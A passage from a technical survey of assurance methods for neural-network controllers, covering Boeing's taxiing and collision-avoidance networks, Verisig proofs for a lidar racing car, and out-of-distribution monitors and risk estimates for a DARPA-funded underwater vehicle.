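In more than 10,000 simulated encounters, the network avoided the intruder and returned to its route 98% of the time. Osipychev and colleagues considered the 2% failure rate too high to use the network without a safety layer. In most of these failures, the aircraft had started so close to the intruder that a conflict was probably inevitable. A fallback could not have helped in those cases either, because they began outside R. The simulations also assumed that information about both aircraft was perfect and that the intruder never reacted.

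Boeing demonstrated the system on a full-size Caravan in 2021 at Grant County International Airport in Washington state. The architecture Cofer later presented used two aircraft, one acting as the intruder. Cofer's examples included several encounter geometries, an intentionally defective network, a moving weather cell and replanning to look further ahead. They show that Collins and Boeing could integrate the system, but they are weak evidence about how often it would fail because they did not include the number of encounters flown or the smallest separation reached.

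In the abstract for a later talk, *Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns*, Cofer wrote that run-time assurance had been used in the flight demonstration to "guarantee" the absence of unintended behaviour. That guarantee can only apply to the system as a whole, and only under its assumptions. Cofer and colleagues found unintended behaviour in a Boeing avoidance network when they analysed it with the model checker Marabou. The network turned away correctly from a dangerously close aircraft flying in the same direction, but it could fail to turn away from an incoming aircraft at the minimum permitted distance, when a safe fallback matters most.

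### Updating the assurance case during taxiing

Monitors and fallbacks deal with immediate danger. Assured Autonomy also aimed for the assurance case to reflect what happens in operation. Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023) explained in *Dynamic Assurance Cases* that engineers normally use an assurance case to approve a system before service and do not expect to update it often. If they have to change the argument later, it may have been invalid from the start.

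Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, added a number that a computer could update during a mission. Their work, which Assured Autonomy also funded, used Boeing's taxiing network. The number, called an assurance measure, was:

Pr(|true distance from centreline| < 2 m)

To calculate it, they built a dynamic Bayesian network, which represents how uncertain quantities affect one another over time. It divided the runway's width into nine bands and gave each a probability of containing the aircraft. For each new image, the calculation combined:

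- the aircraft's probable position at the previous step
- the neural network's previous estimates of position and heading, which had influenced the steering
- a separate position estimate from 280 decision trees trained on runway images
- a detector for unfamiliar images

The assurance measure was the sum of the probabilities of the seven bands within 2 m of the centreline, which was about 95% in one example. The model could also forecast about two seconds ahead, in six steps of 0.33 seconds. Asaadi and colleagues based this period on the time the aircraft would take to leave the runway after crossing the 2 m limit.

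If the probability of being outside the limit reached 30%, the claim that the aircraft was taxiing safely no longer held. The system used this probability to command the aircraft to stop, slow down or continue. The 30% threshold was an engineering compromise between preventing runway excursions and avoiding unnecessary stops.

Asaadi and colleagues compared the measure with the neural network's own position estimates in simulation. The table shows how often each correctly classified the aircraft as inside or outside the 2 m limit.

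| Network's training images | Test conditions | Inside limit: network / measure | Outside limit: network / measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afternoon | Clear, 7:30 am | 85% / 100% | 95% / 100% |
| Afternoon | Clear, 10:15 am | 83% / 100% | 87% / 100% |
| Afternoon | Overcast, 7:30 am | 87% / 100% | 85% / 100% |
| Clear weather | Overcast, 12:15 pm | 100% / 80% | 1% / 99% |
| Clear weather | Clear, 11:45 am | 100% / 98% | 20% / 80% |

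In the overcast midday test, the neural network recognised only 1% of the violations. The measure recognised 99%, but it also rejected 20% of safe positions. At 11:45 am the measure missed a fifth of the violations, which is too many for it to be the only safeguard.

The measure was also partly learned. Asaadi and colleagues built it from about 37,000 images, using the same simulator and camera view as the neural network. They called their validation "not exhaustive" and left for future work the reliability of the software that calculates the measure.

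The 30% threshold could also allow the system to classify taxiing as safe when it had no information about the aircraft's position. Asaadi and colleagues designed the model of the aircraft's movement to spread its probability evenly across the nine bands when its inputs were unlike the data used to build it. If the image provided no further information, the probability of being outside the 2 m limit would be 22%, because two of the nine bands lie outside it, and this is below the threshold. Applying the same threshold to the 1.43 m limit they also tested would avoid this problem, because the probability of being outside would be 44%.

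A drop in the assurance measure can stop an aircraft immediately, but engineers can't tell from it which part of the safety argument was wrong. Asaadi and colleagues therefore proposed that people revise the written argument between missions. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) later connected measurements of safety performance to the risk assessment behind the safety case. With that connection, engineers can question an assumption after repeated problems, even if the aircraft stopped safely each time.

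### Proofs, tests and assumptions

The evidence comes from separate taxiing and collision-avoidance systems.

| Question | Proved | Tested or inspected | Assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Contracts in the taxiing model, using AGREE | Interventions with deliberately bad networks | Monitors detect danger in time; a safe fallback is still available |
| Components | The taxiing monitor selector and contingency manager meet their specifications | More than 10,000 simulated avoidance encounters; the assurance measure on simulated images | Accurate confidence from the position monitors; working brakes; a sound backup planner |
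| Platform | Nothing | The integrated demonstrations | The network cannot bypass, alter or delay the monitors |
| Build | Generated code for the selector and contingency manager | The integrated demonstrations | The remaining code and connections match the design |
| Environment | Nothing | Varied light and weather in simulation; a flight demonstration | Correct braking profiles, predictable traffic, sensors that do not all fail together |

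## A small racing car: proving a neural-network controller safe in closed loop

Run-time assurance is meant to contain a neural network's mistakes. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, also funded by Assured Autonomy, instead tried to prove that a vehicle steered by a network would not crash. They needed a sensor whose readings they could calculate from the vehicle's position, which nobody could do for the taxiing aircraft's camera. They used a lidar, which measures distances with laser beams, on a small racing car in a hallway.

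### Turning a network into differential equations

By 2018, several tools could compute which outputs a network can produce for a given range of inputs. Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Verisig* that these tools rely on constraints made of straight-line pieces, which cannot capture the nonlinear motion of most vehicles. Tools that analyse differential equations can capture this motion, but engineers don't normally write networks in that form, so the Verisig tool converts them.

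It works on networks built from sigmoid units. Such a unit adds up its weighted inputs to get a number x, and its output is 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which always lies between 0 and 1. Now let a quantity g start at 0.5 and change over time according to:

g′ = x · g · (1 − g)

At t = 1, g is exactly the unit's output. If x is 2, g first rises at a rate of 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. It reaches 0.731 at t = 0.5, then slows as 1 − g shrinks and reaches 0.881 at t = 1. The original formula, 1/(1 + e⁻²), also gives about 0.881. The "time" here is only a device for the calculation, unrelated to the vehicle's clock. A similar equation works for tanh units, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1.

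All the units in a layer run together from t = 0 to t = 1. Verisig then uses their final values to calculate x for each unit in the next layer, resets every g to 0.5 and starts again. This produces a hybrid model with a separate stage for each layer, of the same general kind as Carnegie Mellon's model of a robot and an obstacle. The model is exactly equivalent to the network, so Verisig can join it to the vehicle's equations. The vehicle's state then determines the network's inputs, and the network's output determines the steering.

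### Following sets of states

A safety proof has to cover infinitely many starting states, so simulating them one at a time cannot provide one. Verisig passes the combined model to a tool called Flow*, which takes a set of starting states and calculates the set of positions the vehicle could reach at each later moment. If none of these reachable sets overlaps a wall, every run from that starting set is safe.

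No algorithm can calculate reachable sets exactly for every nonlinear hybrid system. Flow* instead calculates over-approximations, which are larger sets guaranteed to contain the true ones. The analysis therefore cannot miss a crash, but it can fail to prove that a safe vehicle is safe, because the larger set may touch a wall that no real run would reach.

The excess tends to grow because each step starts from the enlarged set left by the previous step. Suppose a car is up to 1 m to either side of the centre and its controller halves the offset d at every step. The new offset is d − 0.5d, so the true range shrinks from ±1 m to ±0.5 m after one step. A crude tool that treats the two occurrences of d as independent has to allow for d = 1 in one term and d = −1 in the other, which gives ±1.5 m. After five steps, the true range is about ±3 cm, but the calculated range is ±7.6 m.

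Flow* avoids much of this by describing each set with polynomials, which preserve the connection between the terms, plus an interval for the remaining error. The error still builds up, especially when small changes in a network's input cause large changes in its output. The usual remedy is to split the starting set into small pieces and verify each one separately.

Ivanov and colleagues did this with Mountain Car, a standard reinforcement learning exercise in which a car with a weak engine has to back up one hill to gather enough speed to climb another. The car earns 100 points for reaching the top and loses points for using its engine. They wanted to prove that a car controlled by a network with two 16-neuron layers would always score at least 90. They split the range of starting positions into 13 pieces and proved the property for 12 of them, with each proof taking between 8 and 24 minutes.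 The proof failed for the remaining piece, which led them to a run that scored only 88.

They also verified a simulated quadcopter that followed a planned path past obstacles. If it started within 5 cm of the path in each horizontal direction, it always stayed within 32 cm of the path.

### The track and the lidar

In both exercises, the network received the vehicle's position and speed directly. The F1/10 racing car was more realistic because its network received only lidar measurements. *Case Study* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2020) considered a square track made of hallways joined by right-angled turns. The car could start anywhere in a 20 cm range in the middle of a hallway and drove for 7 seconds, long enough to take one right turn and get about halfway down the next hallway. It had to stay at least 30 cm from both walls.

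The car ran at constant throttle, with a top speed of about 2.4 m/s, so the network only had to steer. It did this ten times a second, about 70 times per run. The model of the car's motion ignored sideways slip because most verification tools could not handle the inverse tangent in the full equations. The researchers saw no significant loss of accuracy at this low speed.

The lidar had 1,081 rays, and the model treated each one as a straight line to the nearest wall, with a maximum range of 5 m. For a wall at distance D, a ray at an angle φ from the perpendicular has the length:

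D / cos φ

Small uncertainties in the car's heading can therefore have large effects on the length of a ray. With D = 0.75 m, turning a ray from 80° to 81° lengthens it from 4.32 m to 4.79 m, while turning it from 0° to 1° changes it by about a tenth of a millimetre. Near a corner, the wall that a ray hits may also depend on the car's exact position. Flow* has to follow each possibility as a separate path, so the computation can grow exponentially with the number of rays.

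### What the researchers verified

Ivanov and colleagues trained their networks with two reinforcement learning algorithms, DDPG and its more stable variant, TD3. Each network had two hidden layers and used 21, 41 or 61 of the lidar's rays. The researchers first split the starting range into pieces 0.5 cm wide and used smaller pieces if the proof failed.

| Training algorithm | Neurons per layer | Rays | Controllers verified | Average time per piece |
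|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 64 | 21 | 2 of 3 | 1.1–1.6 hours |
| DDPG | 128 | 21 | 2 of 3 | 4.5–4.7 hours |
| TD3 | 64 | 21 | 3 of 3 | 1.3–2.4 hours |
| TD3 | 128 | 21 | 3 of 3 | 3.8–6.4 hours |
| TD3 | 64 | 41 | One, except for 2 of 100 pieces | 3.3 hours |
| TD3 | 128 | 41 | 0 of 1 | Unfinished |
| TD3 | 64 or 128 | 61 | 0 of 2 | Unfinished |

Splitting the 20 cm starting range into 0.5 cm pieces requires 40 separate proofs. For the slowest controller, these come to about 255 hours of processor time to verify 7 seconds of driving. Analysing the network accounted for only 5% to 12% of the time with 64 neurons per layer and 17% to 20% with 128. The rest was spent analysing the car and its lidar, so a faster method for analysing networks alone would not have helped much.

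Network size was also a poor guide to how hard a controller was to verify. Verisig handled all three of the larger TD3 networks but failed on one of the smaller DDPG networks. The hardest networks to verify were very sensitive to their inputs, and in simulation the car's path under these networks varied greatly with its starting position.

### The physical car

The researchers then ran the twelve 21-ray controllers on the real car, in a hallway with the same dimensions as the modeled one. Each controller made ten runs with most of the reflective surfaces covered and ten in the unmodified hallway. A run counted as safe if the car did not hit a wall, a weaker requirement than staying 30 cm away.

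| Controllers | Safe runs, reflective surfaces covered | Safe runs, unmodified hallway |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG, 64 neurons per layer | 28 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| DDPG, 128 neurons per layer | 26 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| TD3, 64 neurons per layer | 28 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| TD3, 128 neurons per layer | 27 of 30 | 23 of 30 |

The results don't show that verified controllers were safer than unverified ones, although Ivanov and colleagues concluded that verification was strongly correlated with safe behaviour when no reflections occurred. With the surfaces covered, the ten verified controllers were safe in 90 of 100 runs and the two unverified ones in 19 of 20. In the unmodified hallway, one verified controller crashed in all ten runs, while one that Verisig had failed to verify was safe in eight.

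How hard a controller was to verify may have been more informative than the fact that it was verified. In the unmodified hallway, verified controllers whose proofs needed only 0.5 cm pieces were safe in 52 of 70 runs, compared with 12 of 30 for those whose proofs needed 0.2 cm pieces. But TD3 had produced six of the seven controllers in the better group, so the training algorithm could explain the difference.

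### Why the sensor model failed

The lidar model was accurate for unreflected rays. In scans from a stationary car, more than 90% of these rays were within 5 cm of the predicted length. But the model did not account for reflection. When a surface reflects a ray away, the lidar registers no obstacle in that direction, even if a wall is close by. A controller that receives several such readings near a turn may steer as if the hallway were open. With most reflective surfaces covered, the remaining crashes still came from lidar faults of this kind.

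To test this explanation, the researchers removed five random rays near the turn in simulation. Four controllers were then safe in 24%, 51%, 75% and 83% of runs. On the real car in the unmodified hallway, the same controllers had been safe in 0, 4, 9 and 9 of ten runs. The match is approximate, but it is good evidence that missing rays caused most of the crashes.

The theorem remained true while one of its assumptions about the environment was false, as with the HACMS collision monitor on weak brakes. Correcting this assumption is harder than changing a braking figure, because nobody knew how reflective each surface was. If up to five of the 21 rays could go missing at any moment, the proof would have to allow for 27,896 combinations at every steering decision. It would also fail for any controller that crashes when rays are missing. The researchers tried to train a network that could tolerate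 missing rays, but the learning algorithms they used did not produce one. Another option is to monitor a proof's assumptions while the vehicle is operating, as the program's underwater vehicle did.

### One proof per track segment

A proof that covers one turn is of little use for a whole lap, and following the reachable sets for longer makes the accumulated error worse. Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues (2021), in *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers*, avoided long proofs by building tracks from five kinds of segment: straights, 90° turns to the left and right, and sharper 120° turns to the left and right. Each kind has an entry region and an exit region, which are sets of positions, headings and speeds. The argument has two conditions:

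car starts in the entry region of segment s ⇒ car reaches the exit region of s without hitting a wall

exit region of s ⊆ entry region of s′, for every pair of segments s and s′

A segment's contract therefore assumes that the car enters correctly and guarantees that it leaves correctly. These contracts join consecutive stretches of driving, whereas the AADL contracts in HACMS joined components that run at the same time. If both conditions hold, the car can complete any sequence of segments, however long. Ten segments can come in almost 10 million orders, and the same few proofs cover them all. The guarantee also doesn't weaken with distance, unlike the probabilistic limits for the taxiing aircraft.

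Straights can be any length above a minimum, so Ivanov and colleagues used induction to prove the car safe on them. From the entry region, the car reaches a smaller set of offsets and headings. It then keeps returning to that set as it moves forward, without going near the walls.

The researchers trained separate networks for the two kinds of right turn. For left turns, they mirrored the lidar readings and reversed the steering, and for straights they reused the network for 90° turns. A mode predictor, made up of another six small networks, determines which segment the car is in and when it has left. The predictor can be wrong, since a sharp turn more than 5 m away produces the same lidar readings as a straight, so the proofs cover the complete controller, including any moments when it uses the wrong network.

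An algorithm searched for suitable regions by proposing a box for each one and simulating runs from inside it. If the car finished outside the next box, the algorithm enlarged that box. If the car crashed, the algorithm had to exclude that run's starting state or give up. Verisig then attempted the proof. The researchers repeated the process three or four times with different rewards before they had controllers they could verify.

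Splitting the task also helped with training. Single networks with up to 256 neurons per layer were trained to drive a complete track, but none finished a lap. The composed controller completed the same track in simulation.

### The cost and limits of the segment proofs

The proofs needed a lot of computing, partly because the controller acts only every tenth of a second. The car may be up to 24 cm into a segment before the controller can respond to it, so the researchers had to divide the entry region into 5 mm squares and verify 1,000 pieces for each turn.

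| Segment | Pieces | Average time per piece |
|---|---|---|
| 90° right turn | 1,000 | 5.8 hours |
| 90° left turn | 1,000 | 7.1 hours |
| 120° right turn | 1,000 | 12.2 hours |
| 120° left turn | 1,000 | 11.4 hours |
| Straight, after entry | 20 | 0.9 hours |
| Straight, repeating step | 1 | About 2 minutes |

The total is about 36,500 hours, or more than four years on one processor core. The researchers' 80-core machine would take about 19 days if every core stayed busy. Without the allowance for delayed responses, verifying the turns would have taken only about 208 hours. Once the proofs are complete, a new track made from the same segments needs no further verification.

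The entry region is also very small. The algorithm's version was 8 cm wide and 24 cm long, with headings that varied by less than half a degree, and the researchers enlarged it only slightly for the proofs. It included only one speed, 2.4 m/s. A car in the model stays at exactly 2.4 m/s after reaching that speed, but a real car will not. The theorem also doesn't cover a car that starts from rest.

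Ivanov and colleagues evaluated this controller only in simulation. They again used 21 lidar rays and assumed each measured the distance to the wall correctly. Composition solved the problem of long tracks, but every segment's proof still depended on the lidar model that had failed in the real hallway.

### What closed-loop verification can handle now

Researchers compare tools for this kind of proof in an annual competition. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, in *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report*, reported that some calculations had become up to ten times faster. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, applied four tools to 12 problems, all of them unchanged from 2025. Verisig had taken part in earlier rounds but was not among the four. Some of the problems were:

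| Problem | Neural network | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Car following another car | Five layers of 20 neurons | Keep a safe distance for 5 seconds after the car ahead slows suddenly |
| Simplified car model | One hidden layer of 500 neurons | Reach a target region within 10 seconds |
| Cart on a spring | Three hidden layers of 20 neurons | Reach a target region within 5 seconds |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | Nine networks, each with five hidden layers of 20 neurons | Avoid a near mid-air collision |

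These networks are tiny by the standards of modern AI. They also receive the vehicle's state directly, so the competition doesn't test whether the tools could now handle a full lidar scan or a camera image.

Reachability analysis scales better than checking every possible behaviour, and *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, a 2026 survey, describes it as a scalable way to verify learned controllers. But in *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) still called scalability "the central obstacle" and wrote that the best tools could not yet handle the networks and nonlinear motion of real autonomous vehicles. Methods that move a set of possible states forward step by step lose too much precision, while those that turn the whole problem into one large set of constraints are more precise but cannot handle large networks.

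Their own method starts with quick, rough limits and refines them only where they are too loose for a proof. It keeps track of how the vehicle's states at different steps are related, and much of the work can run in parallel on graphics processors. They reported significant improvements over earlier tools. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) reduces the problem differently, by combining the usual forward calculation with a backward one that starts from a target region and finds the earlier states that lead to it.

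Composition can also help within a single step. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) describes a method for checking whether a proposed condition is an invariant of the kind used in Carnegie Mellon's braking proof. When the researchers checked the network and its surroundings as one problem, the larger cases timed out after an hour, but splitting the problem gave an answer in seconds for networks with up to two layers of 1,024 neurons. For one network, the condition turned out not to be an invariant. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* applies contracts inside a single large network but leaves out the vehicle's motion.

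A proof that uses an invariant can also cover a drive of any length. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) proved in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* that a car in a single highway lane avoids collisions on trips of any length, even if its braking force and reaction time vary. The proof applies to a model whose rules the neural network has to follow. When they applied the proof to the case study, they found inconsistencies between its written specification and its simulator, along with numerous counterexamples.

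### Proofs, tests and assumptions

The physical runs tested the controllers from the 2020 study, while the proofs for complete tracks apply to the controller from 2021.

| Question | Proved | Tested or inspected | Assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Safe segments combine into a safe track of any length | The composed controller on three simulated tracks | The track contains only the five kinds of segment |
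| Components | In the model, ten 21-ray controllers are safe for 7 seconds, and the composed controller is safe on every segment | Twelve controllers in 240 physical runs | Verisig and Flow* work correctly |
| Platform | Nothing | The physical car | The network runs on time, ten times a second |
| Build | Nothing | The physical car | The network on the car gives the same outputs as the one analysed |
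| Environment | Nothing | The length of unreflected lidar rays | No reflections; an accurate model of the car's motion; for the composed controller, a speed of exactly 2.4 m/s |

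## An underwater vehicle: detecting when a learned component leaves its assumptions

The racing car's proofs relied on a sensor model that failed in a real hallway, and no software on the car checked for the mismatch. For Assured Autonomy's underwater vehicle, researchers built monitors to check such assumptions during the mission. Vanderbilt University led the work with $7.4 million from DARPA, according to its project page *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems (ALC)*. The University of Pennsylvania and Northrop Grumman also took part.

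The vehicle had to inspect a pipeline or other structure on the seafloor without a map of the area. Sensing, navigation and communication work poorly underwater, which makes it hard for an operator to step in.

The published results come from several simulated vehicles. An early one had a propeller and fins and used a camera to steer. A later one used sonar and was based on the BlueROV2, a commercial vehicle with six thrusters. The University of Pennsylvania modelled another pipe-following vehicle for its proofs.

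### The ALC toolchain

A neural network's behaviour depends on its training data, so engineers need to know which data produced which network. Hartsell, Mahadevan and colleagues used Vanderbilt's Assurance-based Learning-enabled CPS (ALC) toolchain to record this for the camera-steered vehicle (*CPS Design with Learning-Enabled Components*, 2019). A cyber-physical system (CPS) is a physical system under software control.

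The researchers began with an architecture model containing three interchangeable path planners. One was a conventional program that knew the pipe's true position, which is possible only in a simulator. It steered the vehicle through 24 simulated runs, covering six pipe shapes and their mirror images, each with and without noise added to the path. The researchers then trained networks to imitate its steering from camera images and tested three designs on a new pipe with two bends.

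| Network design | Size | Typical heading error |
|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 3 MB | 0.44° |
| Rausch-Net | 308 MB | 0.59° |
| CaffeNet | 535 MB | 3.64° |

The smallest network did best, possibly because 24 runs provided too little data for the others.

The toolchain gives each data file a hash, a short code calculated from its contents, and stores the hashes with every network trained on those files. If engineers discover a fault in one recording, they can find every network trained on it. The vehicle's assurance case had about 100 blocks, and its main claim was that the vehicle would not hit the pipe. *A Methodology for Automating Assurance Case Generation* (2020) describes how blocks in this toolchain can link to architecture models and to test and verification results. These links make the evidence easy to trace, but people still have to judge whether it is sufficient. The case study includes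 no AGREE-style proof that the parts together make a safe vehicle.

### Scoring an unfamiliar input

*Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020) describes a detector for inputs unlike the training data. The detector uses a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image into a much shorter list of numbers and then rebuilds it. The autoencoder learns from familiar images, so it usually rebuilds those well and unfamiliar ones badly. The detector scores how strange an image is by the squared difference between the original and the rebuilt version.

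To interpret a score, the detector compares it with scores from calibration images, which are familiar images kept out of the training set:

p = calibration scores at least as high as the new score / all calibration scores

Suppose ten calibration images score 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 12. A new image that scores 5 has a p-value of 6/10 = 0.6, so it is ordinary. One that scores 8 has a p-value of 0.2, and one that scores 20 has a p-value of 0.

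A single low p-value is weak evidence, because about one familiar image in 20 falls below 0.05. With a camera taking 20 images a second, an alarm at that threshold would go off about once a second in normal conditions. The detector therefore rebuilds each image several times, with small random variations, and combines the resulting p-values p₁ to p_N:

M = ∫₀¹ (εp₁^(ε−1) × … × εp_N^(ε−1)) dε

For ε = 0.5, each factor is 0.5/√p. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the total by 5, while one of 0.64 multiplies it by 0.625. Ten p-values of 0.01 therefore multiply the total by almost 10 million, and ten of 0.64 multiply it by less than 0.01. The integral averages over all values of ε, so engineers don't have to choose one.

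Finally, the detector keeps a running total S across successive images. For each image, it adds log M, subtracts a constant δ, and resets S to 0 if it is negative. It raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold τ. With δ = 6 and τ = 156, one of the settings tested, images with log M = 10 would trigger an alarm after about 40 frames, and stranger images with log M = 20 would trigger one after 12.

Cai and Koutsoukos also tested a faster detector called deep SVDD. Its network maps familiar images close to a central point, and an image's distance from that point is its score. The detector produces one p-value per image and combines the p-values from the most recent images.

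### Detection rates and delays

Cai and Koutsoukos tested both detectors on simulated cars. In the main experiment, a network estimated the distance to a stopped car from camera images. It had learned from scenes with rain levels of 0 to 20 out of 100. Rain stayed in this range in 108 test runs and exceeded it in 92.

| Detector | False alarms | Missed runs | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, 10 rebuilt images | 0 of 108 | 0 of 92 | 0.93 s |
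| Autoencoder, 20 rebuilt images | 2 of 108 | 0 of 92 | 0.88 s |
| Deep SVDD, 20 recent images, higher threshold | 0 of 108 | 0 of 92 | 0.66 s |
| Deep SVDD, 20 recent images, lower threshold | 1 of 108 | 0 of 92 | 0.60 s |

These are good results, although a car at 90 km/h travels about 17 m in 0.66 seconds. The runs were also short, while an underwater inspection may take many hours. One run that Cai and Koutsoukos describe lasted 7 seconds. Even with no false alarms in 108 runs, the true rate could be nearly 3% per run, or about 14 false alarms an hour if every run lasted 7 seconds.

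Cai and Koutsoukos considered both methods fast enough for real-time use, but rebuilding each image 20 times took about 75 milliseconds, longer than the 50 milliseconds between images. Rebuilding it 10 times took 37 milliseconds, and deep SVDD took about 2.

In another experiment, attackers painted lines on the road to mislead a self-driving car. The detectors raised an alarm in all 105 runs, but the car crashed in only 69. Unfamiliar inputs are not always dangerous, so a vehicle that stopped at every alarm would sometimes stop unnecessarily. In *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Koutsoukos later proposed giving more weight to the parts of an image that affect the network's output. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) addresses how to monitor safety itself in unfamiliar conditions.

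Detection was less reliable on Boeing's airport images. Koutsoukos trained a detector on aircraft and ground vehicles and treated people as the unfamiliar class. The area under the curve (AUC) was about 0.85, meaning the detector scored a randomly chosen unfamiliar image as stranger than a randomly chosen familiar one about 85% of the time.

### When the sea differs from the calibration data

The method guarantees a limit on false alarms for single inputs. If new inputs are exchangeable with the calibration data, the share with a p-value below a chosen threshold is at most about that threshold. The method does not guarantee that the detector will notice an unfamiliar input.

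Combining p-values requires the stronger condition of independence. Cai and Koutsoukos argue that the p-values for the rebuilt images are independent, but all ten images are versions of the same one, so they do not provide ten separate pieces of evidence. In one normal run, the autoencoder rebuilt a speed-limit sign badly, which raised M until the car had passed the sign. For deep SVDD, they acknowledge that successive camera images are not independent. The low false-alarm rates therefore depend on thresholds tuned in simulation.

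Suppose engineers calibrate the detector in clear simulated water and then send the vehicle into a cloudy sea. The detector may score every image as strange and raise constant alarms even if the vehicle steers well. But it might raise no alarm when the vehicle follows an abandoned cable in the wrong direction, if the cable looks enough like the pipe. Recalibrating with cloudy images would reduce the false alarms, but it could also keep the detector from raising an alarm in water where nobody had trained or tested the steering network.

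### Responding to a signal

In *Fault-Adaptive Autonomy in Systems with Learning-Enabled Components* (2021), Stojcsics, Boursinos and colleagues connected monitors to the simulated BlueROV2's mission software. When sonar images became unfamiliar, the vehicle slowed to its minimum speed. If the monitor's signal rose further, the vehicle stopped using the network's estimates of the pipe's position until the images looked normal again.

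Another network identified weak thrusters so the vehicle could rebalance its thrust. A monitor used p-values to accept or reject each result. Stojcsics and colleagues report that the monitor raised the network's recall, normally the share of actual faults it recognises, from 84% to 98%. But the figures for this setting are exactly consistent with each other if 98% is the share of the network's correct results that the monitor accepted. On that reading, the monitor raised the share of accepted results that were correct from 84% to about 95%, a smaller but still useful improvement.

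When the monitor rejected a result, the software treated the thrusters as healthy. This prevented unnecessary changes but could leave a faulty thruster running until the monitor accepted a later result. In the test missions, the complete system took an average of 2.4 seconds to respond. Of the 20 kinds of fault tested, the number for which no run finished fell from eight without the system to two with it.

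### ReSonAte: from warning signals to accident risk

To choose between slowing down, surfacing and continuing, the vehicle needs an estimate of the danger. Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ReSonAte*, calculated one from bow-tie diagrams, which show how a threat can lead to an accident if the safeguards against it fail:

accident rate = threat rate × chance that each safeguard fails, multiplied together

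Suppose a car meets one obstacle a minute. Its steering network fails to slow down in time in 10% of cases, and its emergency brake then fails in 20% of those cases. The accident rate is 1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 per minute. If a monitor detects unfamiliar images, and the network fails half the time in simulations of such conditions, the rate rises to 0.1 per minute. The chance of at least one accident in the next minute is then 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 9.5%.

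The multiplication is valid only if the safeguards fail independently under the measured conditions. As with the taxiing monitors that shared a camera, a common cause of failure such as rain would make the estimate too low unless the calculation accounted for it.

Hartsell and colleagues tested ReSonAte on 608 simulated car runs, which averaged 0.829 collisions per minute. Its changing estimates fitted the collisions better than a constant rate set to that average, which a designer could not have known in advance. ReSonAte tended to overestimate the risk when its estimate exceeded one collision per minute. It has had much less testing on rare accidents, which matter most for a mature vehicle. The calculation took 0.3 milliseconds, but the monitors it relied on increased the car's processing time from 0.024 to 0.217 seconds per cycle.

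The underwater results were preliminary. In one run, a thruster fell to 60% efficiency and the estimated likelihood of a collision rose to 0.25. After the vehicle rebalanced its thrust, the estimate fell to 0.15. Both changes were in the right direction, but Hartsell and colleagues had not yet checked the underwater estimates against many runs. They also proposed withdrawing a claim in the assurance case when the estimated risk exceeded a limit. The vehicle could then surface.

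### Combining confidence in a proof's assumptions

ReSonAte learns from simulated failures how dangerous a warning is. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, started instead from a closed-loop proof like those for the racing car. Their vehicle had to stay between 10 and 50 m from the pipe for the next 30 seconds. The proof relied on two assumptions:

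- The vehicle's distance from the pipe and its heading are in a region where the verification succeeded.
- The vehicle and its sensors behave as the model describes, within stated error limits.

One monitor tracked many possible positions and headings and reported the share that fell inside the safe region. The other tested whether the last four observations were consistent with the model. The researchers adjusted both outputs so that, ideally, an assumption would hold in 80% of the cases where its monitor reported 0.8.

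Both assumptions must hold for the proof to apply, so the basic rule multiplies the two confidences:

M = M₁ × M₂

If the monitors report 0.9 and 0.8, the combined confidence is 0.72. Averaging would be misleading, because confidences of 1 and 0 would give 0.5 even though one assumption was certainly false.

Let e₁ and e₂ be the largest calibration errors of the two monitors, meaning the largest gaps between reported confidence and actual frequency. Ruchkin and colleagues proved that the average calibration error of the product is at most:

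max[4e₁e₂, √(Var M₁ × Var M₂) + e₁ + e₂ + e₁e₂]

The theorem has three further conditions. The assumptions must be independent given the combined confidence. Each monitor must already reflect everything the combined confidence could reveal about its assumption. Knowing the combined confidence must not increase the variance of either monitor's output.

Ruchkin and colleagues wrote that treating the assumptions as independent is conservative unless they share a cause of failure. But when two assumptions must both hold, a shared cause makes the product of their probabilities too conservative. If each holds 60% of the time and they always fail together, both hold 60% of the time, but the product is 36%. The product is too high when they tend to fail at different times, since both might then hold only 20% of the time. Shared causes are dangerous for redundant sensors, where safety requires only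 one to work.

With calibration errors of 0.05 and standard deviations of 0.2, the theorem limits the average error to about 0.14. But the underwater monitors' measured calibration errors were about 0.41 and 0.32, which put the limit above 0.85. The theorem therefore offered little practical assurance for this vehicle, and the evidence for the method comes from the measurements.

These results came from 194 runs in a detailed simulator rather than on the real vehicle. A fin had a 33% chance of getting stuck. The researchers tuned the monitors on half the data and tested them on the other half, repeating this 20 times with different splits. In the table, overconfidence is the largest amount by which reported confidence exceeded the actual frequency of safe outcomes. A negative value means reported confidence was always too low.

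| Method | AUC for predicting safety | Average calibration error | Largest overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position and heading monitor alone | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| Model monitor alone | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Product | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Product squared | 0.82 | 0.24 | −0.04 |
| Weighted average | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Logistic regression | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
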